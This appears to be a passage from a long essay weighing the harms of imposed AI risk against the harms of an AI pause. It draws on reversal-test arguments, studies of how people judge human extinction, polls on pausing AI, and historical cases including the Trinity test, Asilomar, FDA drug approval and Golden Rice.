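Opponents of a pause face a similar question about when new cures will arrive. If delaying cures by a year is terrible because patients will die, getting them a year earlier should be wonderful. Someone who opposes a pause for this reason but also opposes higher taxes for medical research has to explain why the expected date is about right. They could point to the cost of the research, but a pause would also have benefits to weigh against the harm of delay.

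Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to lifespan. This bears on the claim that people already live long enough and would lose little if medical advances from AI came late. In 2004 the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed doubts about much longer lives, but said it would not favour shortening them. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council then needed to give an argument that the present maximum is best.

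The test works less well for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. The best pace of AI development could plausibly lie between a complete halt and the fastest possible race, so someone can reasonably reject both extremes as long as they are open to smaller changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

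### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's second test is meant to address transition costs and risk together. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later, the poison starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning.

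Hardly anyone would put poison back into the water to stop people from ending up with higher intelligence. So people are content with that outcome, all things considered, and have good reason to favour the therapy even if there had never been any poison. Their answer about the poison should already reflect any worries they had about risk or disruption.

A version for AI might start with an earthquake that destroys chip factories and halves the pace of progress. A government restores the old pace with a permanent research programme. When the factories reopen, the programme will make progress faster than before the earthquake. Someone who approved of the programme and would keep it after the factories reopen has a reason to support faster development today, even without an earthquake.

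Suppose instead that a new algorithm doubles the pace of AI progress, and a government uses strict licensing to restore the old pace. Later the algorithm's benefits run out, so keeping the licensing would make progress slower than it was originally. Anyone who approved of the licensing and would still keep it has a reason to support slower development today.

These answers are much less obvious than refusing to poison the water. A person could cancel the research programme or relax the licensing without seeming absurd. Bostrom and Ord accept that returning to the status quo can be sensible. For example, if people had taken growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, they might stop once the cause of the fall had gone, because buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height. A committed pause advocate could also refuse the first step and welcome the slowdown after the earthquake.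 The double test is most useful against people who would defend whatever pace they were used to.

### How people judge human extinction

The judgement that extinction is worse than delayed cures may also depend on how people think about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them from best to worst in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

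The first step kills 80% of people and the second kills the remaining 20%, so the first is larger if immediate deaths matter most. But the second is larger if humanity's future matters most, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the American ones chose the second.

The researchers then changed the story for other participants. The table shows the percentage who thought the second step was larger.

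| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The original answers suggest that most people, like Bostrom in his timing models, think first of people now alive. That weakens any claim that ordinary intuition supports a long pause for the sake of unborn generations. But people changed their minds readily when the researchers mentioned the future, which suggests that many had overlooked it rather than decided it didn't matter. In the last row, the promise of a wonderful future made extinction seem even worse, which is a problem for those who use that promise to promote AI.

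Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, studied how likely extinction would have to be before people made preventing it society's highest priority. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but set the threshold at 30%. The median Chinese participant put the chance at 15% and set the threshold at 40%. These thresholds are about society's priorities, so they don't show that people would accept a 30% risk from a company. Someone can think other problems are more urgent than preventing extinction and still object to a company that raises the risk.

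The level of risk people said they required also had little influence on their priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how large a risk to a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median risk of human extinction they required to make it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. Yet they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the control group did. Up to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences did not change people's priorities either.

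Experiments about AI itself have mostly measured how much people worry about it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich showed people headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms such as discrimination, or AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants still worried more about present problems. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports on another study, which found that perceived usefulness influenced people's opinions of AI applications more than perceived risk did. Neither study asked people to choose between a risky launch and a delayed cure, so they provide little evidence about which imposition people would find worse.

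### Whether the intuition is a mistake

According to the debunking argument, people object to imposed AI risk because they favour inaction and the familiar, and the objection deserves little weight because both tendencies are biases. The experiments give reasonable support to the claim that people have these tendencies, but whether the tendencies are mistakes is a separate question.

Baron and Ritov admit that they can't prove omission bias by showing that people break their own rules, because people often keep to the distinction between doing and allowing when they are fully aware of it. They call it a bias because it prevents people from achieving their goals for outcomes. This criticism is strong against a parent who wants only to keep a child alive and refuses a vaccine that would halve the danger, but weaker against someone who also wants others not to endanger people without permission,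 since that is not a goal about outcomes. Philosophers such as Quinn and Woollard defend the distinction on similar grounds. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings*, a paper on the psychology of guilt, says that psychologists are not the people to decide which morality is better.

Parents in the vaccine experiments disliked a vaccine more when it would kill members of an unknown risk group, even though each child's chance of death was the same. This seemingly irrational preference may also reflect a principle, because it fits Steuwer's distinction between people who are doomed and people who are merely unlucky.

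Researchers can separate a preference for inaction from a moral rule by changing which option requires action. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a well-known case in which pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. In a second version, the man is about to fall on his own, which would also save the five, unless a bystander grabs his arm. Someone who refuses to push him but grabs his arm is following a rule about protecting him, while someone who does nothing in either case may prefer inaction. A similar experiment could ask people who object to launching a dangerous AI whether they would stop one that was about to launch automatically.

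The vaccine experiments also did not test consent, which is much of the complaint about AI. The parents had the right to decide, and the researchers varied the source of the danger but not whether anyone had agreed to it. Even if the distinction between action and inaction were an illusion, Häggström could still object that developers never asked the public. Patients could make the same objection to a pause imposed without their consent. Bostrom and Ord's tests don't settle these objections either, because they apply only to judgements about consequences and leave open whether some actions are wrong for other reasons.

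Caution about change can also be rational. Xiao and colleagues list several reasons economists and psychologists have given for staying with a familiar option, including switching costs, uncertainty about the alternative and the familiar option's success so far. These are good reasons to prefer today's AI models to an untested superintelligence, but poor reasons to prefer today's pace of development, because at that pace companies keep replacing systems that have a track record with untested ones.

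## Surveys and votes: what the public says it would accept

Far more Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a representative panel; 64% thought development was too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a February survey by Pew Research Center, the figures were 63% and 2% (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

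Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want anything from an extra safety test to a permanent ban, so these answers don't show how many people would accept a pause.

### Support for a pause

Polls that ask directly about a pause also find majorities in favour. In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about temporarily pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% were in favour and 16% against.

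A year later Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

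Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that about 60% of Americans already backed a six-month pause in 2023. They also argue that people increasingly see advanced AI as dangerous. General unease has grown in Australia, where the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. It is less clear that fear of extinction has grown, since YouGov found 43% of Americans concerned about it in 2023 and 37% in March 2025.

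Support for a pause falls sharply when people can choose something milder. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels that people choose to join. The ban it asked about would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe, so it was really a pause. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.

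Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. For superintelligence, that is close to the policy that only 21% chose over standards. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. The standards were also described as preventing AI from evading human control, so voters could choose safety without a halt, though nobody yet knows how to ensure such control over superintelligence.

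The Australian philanthropic foundation Minderoo (2026) found a similar pattern. Australians most preferred a balance between safety and innovation, but 69% chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal rules. In both countries, people seem to object more to unregulated development than to development itself.

### Questions that mention a cost

Verasight's question didn't mention any drawback to a pause, while other pollsters have mentioned slower progress or competition from China. The table compares their results. The policies and samples also differ, so the wording can't explain every difference in the results.

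| Poll | Cost of caution in the question | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | None | 67% | 16% |
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Losing ground to countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: formal safety review | Red tape and slower innovation | 65% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: shared international standards | Slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |
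| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might come to lead in AI | 43% | 33% |

Merely mentioning a cost does not seem to turn people against caution. The two largest majorities came from questions that mentioned a cost. However, almost everybody in those polls picked a side, whereas 17% of Verasight's respondents were unsure. The wording of Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) also favoured caution, by asking people to choose between getting AI right the first time and accepting mistakes along the way. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of rivals.

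The lead was smallest when voters had to compare two dangers. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether light regulation was riskier than strict rules that might let a country like China get ahead. More of them considered light regulation the greater risk, but only by ten points, and 23% were unsure. The AI Policy Institute's two questions, printed in full in its *AI Toplines* (2026), gave arguments from both sides, and the question that included the argument about China also got the weaker result.

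None of these questions mentioned the strongest complaint against a pause, that patients might die waiting for a cure. The closest evidence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an autumn survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In that survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. For AI far beyond human ability, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, and 22% called it a bad one.

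In the same survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Many respondents must therefore want the cures and also support a pause. But rating a cure as desirable is easier than deciding whether to let someone die without it.

### How much risk people would accept

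A 2025 Australian survey of 933 people asked more directly how much delay they would accept to reduce risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most supported even a 50-year delay, which is longer than the average person alive today has left to live.

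If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, the ten-year delay would save about 360 million lives on average, but up to 620 million people, many of them old, could die waiting for treatment. As Noetel describes it, the question expressed that cost only in years. Support might well be lower if respondents had to think about the patients who could die.

Respondents also considered a gamble in which AI would solve climate change and add 20 years to people's lives. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return. If only length of life mattered, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33%.

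This result falls between Decker's guess that everyone would take some risk for immortality and Häggström's guess that the average person would balk even at a 1% risk. Twenty years is much less than immortality, but the refusals suggest that a developer can't assume people would agree if asked.

Some respondents may have doubted that AI would deliver the extra years. Others may have refused to gamble with their children's lives, or disliked any company taking such a gamble. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since people are poor at reasoning about small probabilities. In the same survey, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, a high standard that was easy to endorse because respondents didn't have to give anything up for it.

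### Age and income

Bostrom's models imply that old people should favour faster AI development because they have the least time to wait, and that poor people should favour it because they have the most to gain. Polls offer little support for this prediction.

The AI Policy Institute found the opposite pattern for age. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Each age group contained only a few hundred people, but a 32-point gap is too large to be sampling error. Blue Rose Research (2026), in a larger survey of 6,594 people, found a smaller difference in the same direction, with 47% of the youngest group and 41% of the oldest optimistic about AI's future.

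Other polls, however, found more concern about AI among younger adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the Associated Press poll, people under 30 worried more about the speed of development than people aged 60 or older. Semafor reported a poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall. In 2023, YouGov found that 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over.

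Older people may be somewhat more relaxed about the pace of AI, even if they like the technology less. But majorities in every group in the Fox News poll favoured caution, and Axios found little difference between generations.

These findings don't refute Bostrom, because his models describe what would lengthen people's lives, not what people say they want. An 80-year-old might gain from an early launch and still oppose it because she doubts the cures will come or worries about her grandchildren. But opponents of a pause who argue on behalf of old people can't claim that most old people have asked for an early launch.

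There is less evidence on income, but it also goes against the prediction. Bryson Gillette ranked several policies by their support in each income group. An immediate pause came second among households earning less than $50,000 a year, but wasn't in the top three among those earning $100,000 or more. The richer group's top choice was regulating AI like ordinary software.

These rankings don't show how large the difference was, and some respondents seem to have agreed with almost anything. People who knew least about AI also ranked a pause second, yet 39% of them supported unrestricted development as well. Low-income households in the United States are also a weak proxy for the much poorer people elsewhere who, in Bostrom's argument, have the most to gain.

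### Who should decide

People are clearer that they don't trust companies with AI safety. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. American voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24% in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

But many people don't trust politicians to handle AI well. In the Associated Press poll, 39% said neither main party could do a good job of it. The rest were split fairly evenly among those who trusted the Democrats, those who trusted the Republicans and those who trusted both equally. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

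When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second and technology companies fourth. Voters don't choose the members of international scientific bodies, so this result is awkward for anyone who thinks elections should settle the matter. But people may only want experts to judge whether a system is safe. Scientists have no special authority to decide for everyone else whether a given risk is worth taking.

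In October 2025 a group that included Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it could be built safely, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Their statement doesn't specify which public they meant or how to measure its support.

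### The votes on data centres

In November 2026 voters in parts of the United States decided on local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. These were actual votes by people who would have lived near the buildings, so they come closer to collective consent, or its refusal, than any poll. But opponents cited electricity bills, water use and pollution, so these were not votes on AI risk.

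Polls support that reading. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, opposition to new data centres nearby rose 12 points in a few months to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable. In RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 14% named AI itself as their top concern about data centres, compared with 18% each for water and energy.

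At least some of the opposition to data centres must have been about AI or jobs, though. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between a local data centre with no AI rules and no data centre, 57% chose no data centre. That fell to 38% when the centre's AI systems would be subject to safety rules and the deal included job protections, neither of which would have reduced its water use.

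A town can also keep a data centre out without slowing AI much, because the company can build it somewhere else. The voters were deciding whether to accept a local burden, not whether anyone should develop superintelligence.

### Polls and consent

People who tell a pollster they would accept a ten-year delay have not consented to one. They can't see the actual proposal, their answers bind nobody, and many of them have thought about the subject for less than a minute. Their answers might change if they had time to study it, as members of a citizens' assembly do.

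Many people also don't feel strongly about their opinions on AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

People may also support a pause for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction had the least in every demographic group. A truck driver who wants AI slowed down to save his job has a real complaint, but a different one from the complaint about imposed risk.

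A majority in a poll also cannot consent on behalf of the people who disagree. The 8% of Americans who think AI is developing too slowly amount to about 20 million adults, and some of them may be waiting for a medical treatment that AI could help develop. A fair vote could bind them to accept a pause because they would have had the chance to campaign and vote against it, which a poll of 1,300 people does not give them.

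Most of the world had no part in these surveys either. The United States and Australia have less than 5% of the people an AI catastrophe or a worldwide pause would affect. Someone in Nigeria or India might worry less about losing an office job to AI and more about the shortage of doctors.

Polls can still test claims about what the public wants. In these two countries, many more people object to fast, lightly regulated AI development than to slowing it down, even when a question mentions delayed breakthroughs or China. This is evidence against a developer's claim that the public would consent if asked. A government proposing a pause would still have to hold a vote, though it could reasonably expect to win.

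The number of objectors also doesn't measure how much each of them stands to lose, since a dying patient counts the same as a student who finds chatbots irritating.

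## Case histories: earlier risks taken and benefits withheld without consent

Nobody has yet launched superintelligence or ordered a long AI pause, so pollsters can only ask people to imagine them. But scientists and governments have exposed the public to other dangers without asking, and have kept other benefits from people who wanted them.

### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, a secret American programme, exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. Three years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had asked whether such an explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, went ahead without consulting anyone outside the government, and most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding.

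Häggström calls this the one striking precedent for risking everything on the planet. He quotes the end of a report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, who found ignition very unlikely but wrote that the complexity of the argument "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". He adds that the test went ahead anyway. However, a listing by the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences confirms that the report dates from 1946, so its call for further work came after the July 1945 test.

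The people in charge relied on earlier calculations that supported the same conclusion. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's work had put the question "really at rest" (quoted by the physics forum user undefined314).

The 1946 report explains why the physicists were so confident. Heated air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei react with one another and loses it as radiation, so a fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where measurements were lacking, the report used the assumption that made ignition most likely, for example that nitrogen nuclei react nearly every time they collide. Even at the most dangerous temperature, the losses were more than one and a half times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas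 the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

The risk they would have accepted is less clear. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe rejected the figure. With 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, and hardly anyone alive knew that the risk was being considered.

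Fallout from the test did cause harm. Groves had soldiers ready to evacuate people living downwind, but he never gave the order, and the army told the public that an ammunition store had blown up. In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers in New Mexico. Congress made residents of the state eligible for compensation in 2025, 80 years after the test.

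Häggström compares the test to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company's technical report said the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed. The wording is similar to the physicists', but the evidence was much weaker. The physicists could use known physical laws to put an upper bound on the danger, and nobody can do that for a new AI model. However, OpenAI had released weaker models first and could have withdrawn GPT-4 if it had caused problems, while nobody could have stopped the atmosphere from burning once it ignited.

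The United States kept the atomic bomb secret because it was at war, and asking the public for consent would have revealed the project to its enemies. AI companies announce their plans publicly, so they can't give that reason for not asking.

### Asilomar and the Cambridge panel

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. They feared that bacteria carrying new toxin genes, antibiotic resistance or DNA from tumour viruses might escape and infect people, though they had no evidence that this had ever happened. The halt was voluntary, and researchers seem to have kept to it.

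In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists with a few lawyers and some journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would take place in more secure laboratories, and researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain on hold, but for most of the others the halt ended after seven months.

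In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years, as the danger came to look smaller than people had feared. That does not show that the halt was a mistake, because the decision should be judged by what people knew at the time.

Asilomar's weakness was that the scientists had consulted mostly each other. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

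The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something closer to collective consent. When Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA work in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings. The city council then asked the universities to suspend such work and appointed a panel of residents to examine it. The members included a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. They questioned scientists on both sides for about four months.

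The panel concluded that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept the risk. It unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, with stricter safeguards than the federal rules required and a city committee to oversee the laboratories. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February 1977, about seven months after the suspension began. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

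Of the four cases, this one gives the best evidence that ordinary people can make an informed decision about a technical risk in a reasonable time. But it was a small test, and the panel represented only one city, although an escaped germ could have spread beyond it.

The Asilomar statement included no estimate of how much the delay might harm patients, and the harm was probably small. Human insulin, the first important medicine made with the technique, went on sale in the early 1980s, and until then most diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle. But the rules did hinder researchers. In 1978 a Harvard group took its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because it had no suitable high-security laboratory at home.

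A pause in AI would be harder to arrange than the one biologists called for in 1974. Those biologists did the research themselves, mostly with public money, and had little to sell. AI companies have spent enormous sums and could lose customers to any rival that carried on. The biologists could also reduce the danger by weakening the bacteria and checking that they died outside the laboratory. AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent for superintelligence.

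### Drug approval and the patients nobody sees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. Congress gave it much of its present power in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for this.

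Critics of the FDA say that its officials have learned to be too cautious. If they approve a harmful drug, its victims appear on television, but if they delay a good one, the patients who die rarely know that it could have saved them, and neither do their families. This gives officials a reason to err toward delay, even if they care equally about both groups.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But fewer new drugs doesn't necessarily mean fewer useful ones, and companies may have been running out of easy discoveries anyway.

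It is also easy to pick a misleading example. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker then withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. Later trials found that related drugs did prevent deaths after heart attacks, so Wardell was probably right about the class of drugs but unlucky to have chosen practolol.

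#### What the AIDS activists wanted

The AIDS epidemic made previously unseen patients, those waiting for new drugs, visible to the public. On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 people, many of them from the campaign group ACT UP, protested outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They wanted faster approval, access to experimental drugs before trials had finished, and trials that included women, drug users and people of colour. They also objected to giving dying patients a placebo, a dummy treatment used for comparison.

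Two years earlier, researchers had stopped a trial of the drug AZT early, when nineteen patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. The placebo group suffered terribly from going without the drug, but without that group nobody would have known so quickly that AZT worked in very sick patients. A later, longer trial found that giving AZT to people who did not yet have symptoms brought no lasting benefit.

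The activists won much of what they wanted. In 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, such as changes in blood tests, and requiring companies to confirm the benefit later. But in 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, opposed rapid approval of the HIV drug saquinavir and asked for a larger trial. They had learned that patients could get a drug before anyone knew how to use it.

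#### Flanigan's argument

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan goes further than most of the activists did. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), she argues that patients' authority over their own bodies entitles them to take unapproved drugs, just as it entitles them to refuse life-saving treatment. On this view, an official who stops a patient from taking a drug interferes with her decision rather than merely failing to help her, and wrongs her even if the drug would not have worked.

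One objection is that patients can't make an informed choice without trials, and that companies would run fewer trials if they could sell drugs without them. Flanigan would let the FDA keep testing and certifying medicines but end its power to ban uncertified ones. That might work for cautious patients and for insurers who insisted on certification. It would work less well if so many desperate people bought untested drugs that too few joined the trials.

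Her argument is strong when only the patient bears the risk, so it doesn't support an early launch of superintelligence. It does count against a pause that would also block AI-designed medicines whose risks fall only on the people who choose to take them.

#### Whether approval is too strict

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much evidence regulators should demand for different diseases by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial.

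| Disease | Best chance of letting a useless drug through | Usual standard of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 24–28% | Far too strict |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% | Somewhat too lax |

Pancreatic cancer usually kills quickly, and existing treatments do little to help, so patients with it have less to lose from a bad drug and more to lose from waiting. The FDA can set a different standard for each disease, but a government deciding when to permit superintelligence would have to apply one standard to everyone.

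In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the agency's quicker decisions, after Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. So part of the earlier delay had come from a shortage of staff, not from high standards. If the same were true of AI safety, paying for more researchers and inspectors could shorten a pause without anyone accepting more risk.

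Approving drugs quickly can still harm people. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Golden Rice

Drug regulators mostly delay treatments for people who know they are ill, whereas Golden Rice was meant for children whose parents might never have heard of it. Scientists genetically modified the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Severe vitamin A deficiency can cause blindness and make children more likely to die from infections. The inventors announced their success in 2000, but farmers have hardly grown the crop.

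#### How many lives the delay cost

Supporters of Golden Rice blame opponents of genetically modified (GM) food for delaying it, and some of their figures for the harm are very large. Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity* estimates that the delay left eight million children without extra vitamin A over 12 years. That number is not a count of deaths, though it could be misread as one.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life because of a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* explains that this measure includes blindness and other disabilities as well as deaths. If the entire loss came from deaths, at 60 years per child, it would equal the deaths of about 24,000 children.

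Wesseler and Zilberman also tried to explain the delay. Allowing for the option value of waiting for more information, they calculated that India's government must have believed golden rice would impose costs of at least $199 million a year to justify waiting so long. They took this as a sign of the opposition's economic power. The calculation assumes that the government was holding back a finished product. In *Golden Rice* (2016), a reply to critics, they still concluded that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years.

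Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* gives estimates for 11 countries that add up to about 106,000 lives lost between 2006 and 2024, including 79,000 in India and 1,790 in the Philippines. Olvera starts with the number of deaths among children under five, then estimates the share due to vitamin A deficiency and allows for vitamin supplements.

The result depends heavily on how many children vitamin A deficiency kills, a number that has fallen a great deal. *Allow Golden Rice to save lives* (Wu, Wesseler and colleagues) puts it at roughly two million a year in the early 1990s and 266,200 at the start of the millennium. The Global Burden of Disease study put it at around 17,000 in 2021. Olvera estimates that Golden Rice would have saved 10,300 lives that year, about 60% of that worldwide total. That share seems far too high for a food that many families would not have bought, so either Olvera's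 estimate is too high or the Global Burden of Disease figure is too low.

The other problem is the starting date. Olvera assumes that farmers could have begun growing the rice between 2006 and 2013, depending on the country. But the developers of the Philippine version did not apply for field trials until 2017, and one of their witnesses later told a court that an earlier version had affected the plants' growth. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in poor countries, argued in 2016 that activists were not the main cause of the delay, because the plants were not ready. The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe* reports that Greenpeace also denies having kept the rice off the market.

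The true toll is therefore very uncertain. It is probably well above zero, since even a few years of avoidable delay in India could have caused many deaths. But the larger figures depend on blaming opponents for years when nobody had a good crop to plant.

#### The Philippine ruling

The Philippine government permitted commercial planting of Golden Rice in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the public institute that developed the local version. In October 2022, the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the courts to stop both Golden Rice and an eggplant genetically modified to resist insects.

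On 17 April the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the rice's permit. It applied the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious environmental harm. The judges found uncertainty, a possibility of serious harm and a possibility of irreversible harm. They accepted that a comprehensive literature found GM food safe, but said they could not rule out serious risks because of independent studies and anecdotes. They also placed the burden of evidence on "those desiring to change the status quo", meaning the developers and the government.

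The judges also objected that nobody in government was checking whether the rice affected the health of people who ate it. Officials replied that monitoring was unnecessary because tests had found the rice equivalent to ordinary rice. The rules required a local elected official on the committee that assessed each field trial. In Isabela province, the developers applied without one and added one only after getting their permit. The court called the seat an opportunity for public participation and held that leaving it empty made the permit invalid.

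That last point is a reasonable demand for collective consent, though one local politician can give only a weak form of it. The judges' reasoning about risk is weaker. A witness for the developers testified that severe vitamin A deficiency raises the risk of death. A witness on the other side answered that the problem was only moderate and that other foods contain the vitamin. In applying the precautionary principle, the judges discussed conflicting studies, contaminated crops and farmers' livelihoods, but did not estimate how many children might die or go blind because of a halt.

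By Olvera's figures, the Philippine toll would have been roughly 90 to 150 deaths a year. The judges should at least have considered that estimate, even if they then decided that better monitoring justified the deaths or that the number was wrong.

#### What has happened since

The court had also blocked new applications for any GM organism until the government improved its monitoring. According to the Inquirer, it lifted that block in August 2024, citing the right to due process, but kept the ban on growing Golden Rice commercially. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the halt remained in force. Government projects to support the rice had also stopped.

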